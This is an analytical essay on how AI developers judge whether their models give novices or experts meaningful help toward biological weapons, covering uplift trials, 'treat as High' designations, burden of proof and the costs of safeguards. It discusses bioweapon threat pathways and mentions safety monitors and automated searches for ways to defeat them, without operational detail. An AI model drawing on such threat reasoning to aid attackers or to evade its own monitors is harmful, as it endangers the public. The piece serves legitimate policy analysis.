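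OpenAI has not reported novice scores of this kind for its own written tests. The scores show that novices can get useful answers from a model even when they have to decide what to ask and which answer to trust. But the novices missed much of the benefit the models could have given them. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who had models to help them. A model's own score will therefore often overestimate what a novice could achieve with it.

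Novices were also overconfident, with or without AI models. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with the models and about 35% without them.

The study's design weakens the evidence for its headline figure. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, completed the multiple-choice and short written problems. They alternated between working with and without the models, in an order that was not randomized. A second group of 47 people with scientific or engineering backgrounds did the programming and design tasks, and the researchers assigned them at random. Some participants had experience evaluating AI models, so they may have been better than ordinary novices at getting answers from the models. The gains are large enough that a real effect is likely, but its size among people with basic biology training is much less certain.

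Novices did no better with the models on a long virology design task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage because novices no longer had to search for the information. The models did not have the paper unless they found it themselves. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so this result deserves little weight. Still, it suggests that models help partly by finding the right source, which fits SecureBio's view that ChatGPT agent was most useful on tasks that required searching the literature.

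Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials also found notable uplift when novices used its model to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. This contributed to Anthropic's decision, similar to OpenAI's, to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But the evidence concerned only plans, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, for example eight to ten.

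### The dispute over tacit knowledge

One explanation for the gap between written work and laboratory work is that models supply information, while novices mostly lack skill. Zhang and colleagues call specialised expertise and tacit knowledge an important historical barrier to biological weapons, citing 2014 work by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes. They argue that AI models may now be lowering that barrier. However, their tasks all took place on a computer, and they acknowledge that the effect in a physical laboratory is still an open question.

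Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) begin *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* with the sceptical view that skill, more often than knowledge, is the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. Five used the internet and o1, an older OpenAI model, and five used only the internet.

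Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. In both groups, an expert helped participants who got stuck, which a novice working alone would not have. It is unclear how many people without o1 had succeeded after a second attempt, because Romero-Severson and colleagues report three of the five, but their description of the attempts adds up to two.

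Their early trials with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound are more informative about skill. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A trained technician would ignore this advice immediately, but a beginner might spend time looking for the button. Volunteers also found the video and sound distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, but volunteers then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

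Hong and colleagues provide evidence for both sides of the dispute. More than 90% of their participants failed to complete the core sequence, whether they had AI models or only the internet, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to practise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model or other resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging whether they look healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. As the trial went on, the model group came to find the models less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

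In the internet group, 42 of the 76 people grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Five completed the entire core sequence without a mentor or an AI model. Almost none of them should have succeeded if tacit knowledge could pass only from person to person, so videos and repeated attempts evidently replaced some of a mentor's instruction.

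The pattern across tasks also fits poorly with the view that models help with information but not with skill. The models helped most clearly with cell culture, which depends heavily on practical skill. They helped least with DNA assembly, much of which is information work, such as analysing sequences and choosing the right materials, and they often got this work wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, novices scored 77.8% with AI models and 16.7% without them on a programming task about designing DNA fragments. Those novices could program and had a well-defined problem, whereas the laboratory participants had to work out what the problem was, explain it to a model and recognise a bad answer.

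At least part of the difference between the studies therefore seems to come from how people use models, and tacit knowledge probably explains another part. This matters for predicting the effects of newer models, which could make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences or flag important details a user has left out, even if nobody's manual skills improve. But teaching someone to recognise unhealthy cells may require a model that can watch them work. In the Hong trial, 40% of the people with AI models never uploaded an image, so they did not use the help with visual judgement that was already available.

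### Newer models, older baselines and longer projects

None of these trials tested a 2026 model in a laboratory. The strongest OpenAI model in Hong and colleagues' trial was GPT-5, which was included only for the final weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol has since outscored o3 on SecureBio's virology test, but nobody can tell from a gain on a written test how many novices would succeed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

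The trials also used a later baseline than the framework does. Participants without AI had the internet of 2023 to 2025, whereas the framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Researchers could come closer to the framework's baseline by limiting the comparison group to pages and videos published before 2022, though this would probably make little difference for basic laboratory techniques, which have been well documented online for years.

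OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent assumes that an attacker would need to use a model persistently for "weeks or months". Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks, which is much closer to that scenario than the few hours OpenAI allowed in its GPT-4 trial. But each participant could work for only about 156 hours and was not allowed to study at home. Someone who worked 40 hours a week for six months would have more than six times as long. The model group was ahead on most steps when the trial ended. With more time, its lead might have grown, or the internet group might have caught up.

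The participants did not have to carry out a complete project either. The tasks were separate exercises, some of them simplified, and participants did not need to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. A real attacker would have to complete the whole project while avoiding detection. The trial was therefore easier than a real project, but it also left out work, such as planning purchases and finding suppliers, in which a model might help more than it does with laboratory work.

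A trial like this also takes longer than OpenAI usually takes between model releases. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published their results in February 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, but the trial had barely tested GPT-5.

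## How inconclusive evidence led to a High designation

OpenAI had to decide how to release ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking before any laboratory trial could show whether they helped novices. Its written tests and expert assessments gave mixed results. It applied High safeguards to both models but gave a different reason for each.

### The decision rule

Under version 2 of the framework, SAG can find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI says that if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, SAG may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold and recommend no further action.

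The rule is vague about mixed results because OpenAI does not specify how many tests a model must pass or whether some count more than others. In 2025, readers also could not tell which scores counted as passes. In the biology section of the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI compared the scores with those of human experts but named no indicative thresholds. In the GPT-5 card, it named only one, for TroubleshootingBench.

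Treating a model as High lets OpenAI release it with High safeguards while leaving open whether it needs them. A deep dive seems the natural response to inconclusive evidence, but a laboratory study takes months, and OpenAI does not say whether it may release a model while SAG waits for the results. According to OpenAI, SAG recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High and later recommended the same for gpt-5-thinking.

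The framework neither lists nor forbids this fourth option. The passage that comes closest to supporting it commits OpenAI to begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but does not mention releasing a model with those safeguards in place. Still, it would be strange for OpenAI to build safeguards for a model that might be dangerous and then release the model without them.

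The framework also commits OpenAI to publishing its reasoning for each major deployment decision. OpenAI published one paragraph of reasoning for ChatGPT agent's biology designation and two sentences for gpt-5-thinking's. It has not published SAG's own reasoning for either model, though that reasoning is documented internally and employees can ask for a summary.

### Different reasons for the two models

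In June 2025, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level, Fortune reported. The forecast was not about a particular model, and OpenAI did not claim in July or August that the forecast had come true.

OpenAI wrote that it treated ChatGPT agent as High because its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, the agent was an incremental improvement on them, and a series of such improvements can take a model past the threshold. It did not identify which results showed the improvement.

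Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision on social media when the agent launched. He acknowledged that the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. He also rejected the view that models only provide information people could find with a search engine, though he conceded that this might have been true in 2024. The trial by Zhang and colleagues later supported his position for written problems, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle the question for practical work.

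Three weeks later, OpenAI gave a weaker reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High. It said the model "remains on the cusp" of the High capability, which implies that it probably had not reached it. OpenAI was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for potentially more capable updates. The introduction to the same system card describes the decision as precautionary and does not mention readiness.

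The precautionary argument for safeguards is that they protect people in case the current model is more dangerous than it seems. Readiness is a separate argument that would hold even if OpenAI were certain the current model was harmless, because using safeguards now would give the staff and software time to improve before a dangerous model arrived.

The framework's rules for updates strengthen the readiness argument. An incremental update needs a new assessment only if its capabilities rise unexpectedly far. Versions that OpenAI fine-tunes from a model it has determined to be below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. So if SAG had found gpt-5-thinking to be just below the threshold, a modest update could have crossed it without triggering a review, and treating the original model as High prevented this.

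The models could also become more capable without any update. gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel. Because this can raise scores and the model was already close to the threshold, OpenAI also ran its biology tests on the pro version and treated the model as High in both settings.

The two explanations don't make clear why OpenAI placed its older models on the cusp of High, suggested that ChatGPT agent might have passed it, and then placed the newer gpt-5-thinking on the cusp again. OpenAI may have considered the agent more capable in biology because of its research tools. The agent still had the best score on ProtocolQA when OpenAI published the GPT-5 card. Or OpenAI may never have thought the agent had crossed the threshold either, and described its uncertainty differently the second time.

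### Ruling a capability in or out

A developer can require safeguards only if it has ruled a dangerous capability in, or require them unless it has ruled the capability out. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model is released without safeguards under the first policy and with them under the second.

Suppose a developer counts 95% confidence as proof and thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. It can't rule the capability in or out, because it is only 30% confident that the model has crossed the threshold and 70% confident that it hasn't. How it treats the model therefore depends on whether it requires proof that the capability is present or proof that it is absent.

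The companies' statements differ in how much they reveal about these chances. The table compares four of them.

| Model and date | What the developer stated about the threshold |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic had not determined that the model had passed its threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold in biology |
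| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | OpenAI had no definitive evidence, and the model remained on the cusp |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |

OpenAI's 2025 disclaimer, "We have no definitive evidence", conveys less than Anthropic's statement, "We cannot rule it out", although the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's wording means that the chance is high enough to take seriously, while OpenAI's would be true however small the chance was. The suggestion that ChatGPT agent had a real chance of being High comes from the rest of the paragraph, where OpenAI describes its earlier models as close to the threshold and the new one as better.

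The companies' policies also differed. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required it to treat a model as having passed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Two months later, OpenAI could not show this for its own model, and its framework does not assign the burden of proof to either side. In both 2025 cards, OpenAI says it had "chosen" to be precautionary, and the framework does not require it to make the same choice again.

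Strictly requiring proof of safety would put High safeguards on nearly every model, because test scores give only a lower bound on capability. A developer therefore needs to decide how small the chance that a model has reached the High threshold must be before it can go without those safeguards. Neither OpenAI's framework nor its 2025 system cards give a figure.

OpenAI does not apply the same standard to every threshold. In summer 2026, it took action in cybersecurity because it could not rule out Critical capability. In biology that July, none of the GPT-5.6 models passed any of the three tests for Critical capability, and OpenAI concluded that they did not need to be treated as Critical. It reached the same conclusion about Astra, which failed all four of the newer tests. The rules allowed OpenAI to rely on low scores, but these scores are lower bounds on the models' capabilities, and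 OpenAI concedes that thresholds for some of the tests are difficult to set.

### Weighing the cost of precaution

Whether precaution is worthwhile depends on the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and the burden of the safeguards. OpenAI has not published estimates of any of these, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose High safeguards cost $40 million a year, including the cost of blocking legitimate research, and would prevent half of the biological attacks that the model would otherwise make possible. Suppose also that an attack would do $200 billion of damage, which is within the framework's definition of severe harm, and that OpenAI believes there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The table shows how much a High model would have to raise the yearly chance of an attack for the safeguards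 to be worth their cost.

| Added yearly chance of an attack if the model is High | Harm prevented per year if the model is High | Expected harm prevented, at a 20% chance that it is High | Chance of being High at which safeguards pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $2 million | Never |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $20 million | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $200 million | 4% |

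The safeguards are worth far more than they cost in the last row, even if the model is probably not High, but they are not worth their cost in the first row even if it certainly is. So the huge damage an attack could do does not by itself justify precaution. It also matters how many people want to carry out an attack and would try to use the model, which none of OpenAI's capability tests measure. Many people would refuse to weigh deaths against dollars at this rate, and giving deaths more weight would strengthen the case for safeguards in every row.

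The safeguards place a real burden on legitimate users, though it is hard to put in money. OpenAI's second monitor for ChatGPT agent, a reasoning model that judges whether biology content is safe to show, caught 84% of the dangerous material in one test. About 35% of what it flagged in that test was acceptable, according to OpenAI. The company chose difficult cases for the test, so the error rate in ordinary use could be quite different. OpenAI planned to reduce the burden on legitimate researchers by giving vetted institutions a less restricted version.

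Testing the safeguards also takes a lot of computing power. For the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of data-centre chip, to search automatically for ways to defeat the safeguards. The search was not limited to biology.

The example also shows why a second designation may need less evidence than the first. Much of the cost of safeguards comes from building them, and OpenAI expects to reuse many of them between deployments. Suppose that reuse cuts the yearly cost from $40 million to $10 million. In the middle row, safeguards are then worth their cost if there is a 10% chance that the model is High, instead of 40%. At a 20% chance, protecting the second model would be justified on cost alone, but protecting the first would not. The saving would be smaller for a very popular model, because monitoring each conversation adds to the cost.

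Introducing safeguards early can be worth the money even if the current model is harmless. Suppose OpenAI plans an update in six months that has a 60% chance of being High, and a High model adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack. Safeguards prevent a quarter of the harm in their first six months of use and half after that. Starting now then saves an expected $15 million during the update's first six months. Running the safeguards for the six months before the update costs $5 million, so under these assumptions OpenAI should start now.

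These calculations support acting before the evidence is conclusive, but further testing is still worthwhile. If a trial showed that the chance of a model being High was 2%, OpenAI could remove safeguards whose drawbacks outweighed their benefits. If it showed that the chance was 90%, OpenAI would have reason to spend more on them. Treating a model as High makes the trial less urgent because the protections are already in place, but the result would be no less useful.

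### Why the line fell after o3

AI Lab Watch mainly objects that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. It agrees that the agent might give novices meaningful help, but thinks OpenAI had not ruled this out for o3 either. It points out that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift. If the precautionary argument is sound, it should have applied to o3 in April.

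The argument from small steps isn't enough on its own to meet this objection. If each model is slightly better than the last and the series eventually produces a High model, some model must be the first to cross the threshold, but the argument doesn't show which one. It would have applied equally well to o3, which was also an improvement on earlier models.

OpenAI can justify treating two similar models differently even if it doesn't know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose it measured uplift as the increase in the percentage of novices who complete a task, and thought the threshold for "meaningful" uplift was equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 40 percentage points. A model that adds 29 points would have a 45% chance of being over the threshold, and one that adds 31 points would have a 55% chance. If OpenAI required safeguards at a 50% chance or higher, only the second model would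 get them.

Any policy with a cut-off will sometimes separate nearly identical models, so OpenAI was not necessarily inconsistent in treating o3 and ChatGPT agent differently despite their similarity. But a cut-off justifies the different treatment only if OpenAI set it before assessing the models. If OpenAI had required safeguards at 40%, both models in the example would have needed them. OpenAI has not published a cut-off, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied the same one to o3 and ChatGPT agent.

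The best reply to AI Lab Watch is that the agent was better than o3 at finding and combining many sources, which the written tests barely measured. Novices often don't know where to look, so better research could matter more to them than a higher score on troubleshooting questions. SecureBio's evidence for the improvement is thin, but it gives OpenAI a reason to distinguish between the two models.

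That reply does not work for gpt-5-thinking, which SecureBio found broadly similar to o3 without noting any comparable advantage. The second decision therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's readiness argument, which explains why OpenAI might protect a model no more dangerous than one it had released without High safeguards.

OpenAI's standard of proof seems to have changed more than its evidence. In April 2025, the month it released o3, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had shown even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. By July, it no longer claimed to have ruled out that danger for the agent, whose scores were similar. The change was an improvement, because the written tests could not support the April claim, but it makes the difference between o3 and the agent look larger than the evidence suggests.

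OpenAI also had an institutional reason not to classify o3 as High, because doing so would have meant that it had released the model without the protections its own policy required. The "treat as High" designation avoided this problem by making no finding about either model. There is no public evidence that this influenced SAG, but OpenAI assesses its own compliance and so had an interest in where the threshold was drawn.

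The High designation changed OpenAI's case for releasing a model. Before July 2025, its main argument was that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. With ChatGPT agent, the claim of safety came to depend on the safeguards, which AI Lab Watch calls "load-bearing". Safeguard failures therefore became more serious, and errors in the capability assessment less so.

### From "treated as" to "met"

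In each of OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the biology section is more cautious than the summary. OpenAI's wording sometimes suggests that the High designation is now a firm finding rather than a precaution.

| Model | Wording in the introduction or summary | Wording in the biology section |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | Biology tests "met our threshold for High capability" | "treating this launch as High capability" |
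| GPT-5.6 family, July 2026 | OpenAI has "determined" that all three models warrant a High designation | "precautionarily treated as High" |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI has determined that Astra "reaches" the High level | "precautionarily treated as High" |

OpenAI's wording did not become steadily more certain. It used "met" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June, but a month later it again described the designation of GPT-5.6 as precautionary. Some of the wording may have been copied from one card to the next. For example, Astra is a single model, but OpenAI still concludes in its passage on Astra that "these models" should be treated as High, as it had for the three GPT-5.6 models.

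The most likely explanation for "met" is that OpenAI was referring to the thresholds on its tests. Its exact claim about GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was that the evaluations met the threshold. Reaching a test's indicative threshold is a warning sign and doesn't establish that the model has reached the capability threshold. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was also available only to approved scientists and institutions, so nobody had to determine what an ordinary novice could do with it before its release.

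OpenAI now explains more clearly how it reaches the designation. For GPT-5.6, it reports that the models were above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, and concludes that it should treat them as High as a precaution. It gives the same reason for Astra. Neither biology section repeats the 2025 disclaimer about definitive evidence. OpenAI still doesn't explain whether two passes out of four would have been enough, or why it counts the two tests it suspects are saturated.

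The thresholds on individual tests can also change. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern on a protein-binding test that it uses for Critical capability. In July, after consulting 20 independent experts, it was using 30%. The lower figure is more cautious, and revising a threshold on expert advice is reasonable. But a model that scored 40% would have reached the level of concern in July and not in June, with the same capabilities.

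OpenAI's description of the High threshold also changed. The 2025 cards referred to "severe biological harm", while those for GPT-5.6 and Astra refer to "known severe threats", which is closer to the framework's wording and easier to satisfy. Models could therefore have come closer to meeting the threshold between 2025 and 2026 partly because OpenAI was describing a different capability.

None of these three cards identifies a result that led OpenAI to move from a precautionary High designation to treating the threshold as met. The biology sections for GPT-5.6 and Astra list "previous wet-lab uplift studies" among the evidence, but do not identify the studies or report their results. OpenAI may mean the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which participants used its models, or unpublished work. The Hong trial's main result would not justify a firmer verdict, because people with AI models completed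 the core sequence no more often than people without them.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI changed its verdict on Astra in less than a month. It at first could not rule out Critical capability, then declared the threshold met. OpenAI said Astra met it because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

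OpenAI could reach that verdict quickly because the Critical threshold in cybersecurity describes what a model can do by itself, so testers can give the model tasks and observe what it does. A comparable verdict on the High threshold in biology would require testing novices as they use a model.

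## Whether help to experts is the better measure

OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent, which describes how someone might misuse the model, contains two routes to biological harm, one involving novices and the other experts. If experts are the greater danger, better trials with novices would only give OpenAI a more precise measure of the lesser risk.

### Two pathways, one threshold

OpenAI describes Pathway 1, in which novices acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it, as the "threshold of record" for High capability. Pathway 2 is "directly uplifting experts to create, modify, and deploy known biological threats". Experts raised this second scenario during the threat modelling, and OpenAI says it mitigated the risk before launch, but no capability threshold corresponds to it. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for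 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on threats from weapons of mass destruction, calls the two pathways "Novice Uplift" and "Expert Enhancement".

The expert pathway, Pathway 2, is also the only one that includes modifying a threat, which could make the threat more dangerous. It is therefore closer to the Critical threshold, which concerns experts and new threats, than its placement alongside the High threshold suggests.

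OpenAI could use the same safeguards for both pathways because it designed them around the steps of an attack. It looked for "critical steps" that an attacker must complete, that recur across states, terrorist groups and individuals, and in which AI could play a central part. It also sorts the model's answers by what they would enable, regardless of who is asking, so a safeguard against helping with a critical step applies to experts and novices alike.

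The missing threshold would therefore matter mainly for a model that helped experts but not novices. According to OpenAI, such models existed in 2024.

### The Medium ratings of 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview and o1-mini Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. It found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but concluded that they could not enable non-experts to create one, because the work requires hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace". OpenAI considered the risk limited because the experts already knew so much, but thought the capability might be an early sign of later developments. In December, OpenAI (2024) gave the full version of o1 the same rating for the same reasons, and OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* also reports a Medium rating.

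For part of the evidence, OpenAI had biologists compare two answers to each of a set of long questions about biological threats, one from a model without its safeguards and one from a human expert. The human answers came from the three highest-scoring answers that experts with internet access had written for an earlier study. The table shows how often the biologists preferred the model's answer.

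| Model | More accurate | Easier to carry out in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 75% | 80% |

These are impressive scores against strong human answers, but they measure the quality of a document. Nobody tried the procedures, so the second column shows biologists' predictions about what would be easier. The scores also don't measure uplift, since a specialist who can already do the work may gain little from a well-written account of it.

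OpenAI came closer to measuring uplift when it gave six biologists a week with o1-preview to answer the same kind of question. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone and said it sped up their searches. Only two said it significantly helped by providing information they would not have found online. The model also invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols. OpenAI had described this exercise as comparing experts' performance with and without the model, but the card contains only their opinions and no scores.

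OpenAI could release a model with a Medium rating. Planned Obsolescence, the blog that published Righetti's criticism of the o1-preview tests, points out that this rating did not commit the company to any special precautions. A High rating would have blocked the model's release until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium.

OpenAI did act on the Medium rating, however, even though the rating required nothing. In the December card, OpenAI lists stronger safeguards that it adopted in response to the o-series models' growing abilities and their Medium ratings. It filtered sensitive material out of the training data, trained the models to reason about its safety policies before answering, and increased its monitoring for misuse in this area. These changes are an argument against OpenAI's later view that the lower levels had no operational role.

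The old scale also made expert assessments more informative. When Signature Science's specialists tested whether o1 could help design novel threats, they rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium and 12 Low. In July 2025, OpenAI reported only that none of the ChatGPT agent scenarios was Critical, so readers can't tell how the newer model compared with o1.

If help to experts with known threats had been enough for a High designation, OpenAI would have needed High safeguards in September 2024, ten months before it introduced them. Whether requiring them that early would have been sensible depends on how much danger the experts pose.

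### Why experts might matter more

The simplest argument for measuring help to experts follows from OpenAI's reason for clearing o1-preview, which was that the model can't supply laboratory skill. If novices fail because they lack that skill, a model is most dangerous when used by people who already have it. Such people can also recognise many of the model's mistakes before acting on them. In the ChatGPT agent survey, the experts surveyed expected the largest gains among graduate students and researchers from other fields who had laboratory experience.

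Trained people were also behind the best-known attacks of recent decades. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that killed at least 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited people with graduate training in chemistry and biology.

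These cases support the argument less directly than they appear to. Ivins was among the most knowledgeable people in the world on anthrax, so if the FBI was right that he carried out the attacks, a chatbot would have added almost nothing. His case would show that an expert can be very dangerous without receiving any uplift. Aum is the better example, because its attempts at biological weapons failed despite its money, laboratories and trained staff. Its staff had skills to build on and problems left to solve, so good advice might have changed the outcome.

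Past attackers are also a biased sample of the people who wanted to make such weapons. Before AI models, people without training could seldom make them, so nearly all successful attackers would have been trained, however many untrained people wanted to try. If models remove that barrier, future attackers may not resemble past ones.

Another argument for the expert measure is that safeguards may be less likely to stop experts. OpenAI expects an attacker to use a model persistently over weeks or months, which Teran notes makes it feasible to detect them before they succeed. That expectation fits a novice, who has nearly everything to learn. A specialist may need help with only one or two problems, and a legitimate researcher might ask about the same ones. If safeguards stop a larger share of novices than of experts, more of the risk that remains after release will come from experts, even if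 novices would pose the greater danger without safeguards.

### Why OpenAI might still measure novices

Far more people have taken some university biology than have worked for years with dangerous viruses. Unlike most novices, experts also have careers to lose, colleagues who might notice what they are doing and, in some laboratories, security checks to pass. OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2023, when it cited experts' reputations as a reason to consider the risk limited.

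Help can also let a novice do something they could not do before, while an expert may only find the work easier. The outcomes that OpenAI tracks must be "net new" compared with what the tools of around 2021 allowed, and it says an outcome can be new because of its scale, the "threat actor" or the cost. A novice who makes a known weapon easily qualifies as a new kind of threat actor, but a case involving a specialist who could have made the same weapon in 2021 would have to qualify on scale or cost.

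The mention of cost, however, means the criterion could also cover some help to experts. If a model let one specialist do in three months what had taken a team of five two years, the outcome would be new at that cost, even though the weapon and the skills already existed. It would be hard to say the same of a model that saved the specialist a fortnight. So the criterion favours a threshold based on novices but does not rule out one for large gains among experts.

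The framework's description of the danger doesn't exclude experts either. The High threshold exists because of attacks by non-state groups using known threats, and an attack involving a trained member of such a group would fit that description. OpenAI also defines the whole biological category as a model's ability to "accelerate and expand access to" research and skill-building. Although expanding access mainly concerns novices, acceleration can help people who already have access.

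A practical objection to an expert threshold is that almost any model good enough to be useful in biology would cross it, as o1-preview arguably did in 2024. The safeguards would then apply to the scientists whom OpenAI most wants as customers. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents AI's ability to help "expert teams move faster" as a way to identify threats and develop countermeasures, but the same acceleration could help an expert with bad intentions.

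For its specialist model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI vets users instead of running its usual monitors, which block dangerous answers as the model produces them. It approves organisations, limits access to staff with a legitimate need, and requires customers to guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. Vetting seems better than refusing all experts, but it depends on judging people and institutions correctly. According to the FBI, the anthrax attacker was a government scientist with authorised access to the agent.

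### What decides which group matters more

The two cases disagree largely about quantities, so a simple model helps to show where the disagreement lies. For each group of potential attackers:

**added deaths per year = people with intent × attempts per person per year × change in the chance of success × deaths per successful attack**

Uplift is the change in the chance of success compared with using the tools of 2021. The other three factors depend on the people and the weapon. All the numbers in this table are invented.

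| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attempts per person per year | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of success without the model | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with the model | 20% | 0.11% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 500 |
| **Added deaths per year** | **50** | **5** |

The ten experts make an average of one attempt every two years between them. The model adds ten percentage points to their chance of success, so it causes one extra successful attack every 20 years, or an average of 50 deaths a year. The novices make ten attempts a year between them, but the model adds only a tenth of a percentage point to their chance of success. It therefore causes one extra successful attack by novices every 100 years, or an average of five deaths a year, a tenth as many as it causes by helping experts.

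If 20,000 novices have intent instead of 1,000, and nothing else changes, the added deaths caused by novices rise to 100 a year, twice the figure for experts. The two groups are equal at 10,000 novices, so with these numbers novices must outnumber experts by more than 1,000 to one to cause more of the added deaths. Nobody knows the real ratio, and testing a model can't reveal it, though intelligence agencies might be able to estimate it.

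A better model can also reverse the answer. Suppose a later model raised the original 1,000 novices' chance of success to about 2% but helped experts no more than before. Novices would then account for about 100 added deaths a year. This suggests that the two measures suit different times. While models are too unreliable for novices to use, most of the added risk may come from experts. As models get better at guiding and correcting people, most of it may come from novices, who are the larger group. OpenAI's description of expert help as a leading indicator fits this sequence.

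Experts also have less room to improve than novices. Someone who would succeed 90% of the time without a model can gain at most ten percentage points, while a novice who starts near zero could gain almost a hundred. A model should therefore give the most accomplished specialists little uplift, as the Ivins case suggests.

The largest effect may be on people whose skills fall between those of novices and experts. Suppose there are also 100 people with intent who have good laboratory skills but have never worked with dangerous pathogens. Each has a 2% chance of attempting an attack in a given year, a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 6%, and a successful attack kills 800. The model's help to this group would add 80 deaths a year on average, more than its help to the experts and novices in the table combined. OpenAI's survey identified this group as likely to gain most, but the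 framework doesn't clearly class them as either novices or experts.

The model leaves out some effects that could change the result. It holds the number of attempts fixed, but people may be more likely to try if they learn that an AI model can help them, and that effect is probably larger for novices because they had less reason to try before. It also treats novices and experts as separate groups. A terrorist organisation with no biologist must recruit one or do without, and an AI model that replaced the recruit would make a group of novices more like a group of experts.

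### Evidence that models help skilled people

There is more evidence about skilled users than about novices, but most of it concerns writing and planning. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, the biologists gained more than the students, but the biologists also had a less restricted version of the model. In 2026, SecureBio's biologists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift.

Some laboratory evidence is more direct. In December 2025, OpenAI reported on work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a common and harmless procedure for copying DNA. The model proposed changes, scientists tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. OpenAI reported that the best version was 79 times as efficient as the original. The work was divided much as it would be for an expert attacker, in that the model suggested ideas and trained people did the laboratory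 work.

The 79-fold figure compares the final procedure with the first one, not with what the same scientists could have achieved without GPT-5, so it doesn't measure uplift. If they could have made the procedure 40 times as efficient on their own in the same number of rounds, the model would have roughly doubled their result. Efficiency also matters only when it limits the project, and a researcher who already gets enough material gains little from getting 79 times as much. The experiment does show that a model's suggestions can work in the laboratory, which no written test can establish.

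In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true because CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model can help a capable team a great deal and still fall short of CB-2, either because the help isn't large enough or because it doesn't extend to novel weapons.

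This is a stronger statement about skilled users than any OpenAI made about ChatGPT agent or gpt-5-thinking. A reader who learned only that the model was below the CB-2 threshold might assume it gave experts little help, when its developer had concluded the opposite.

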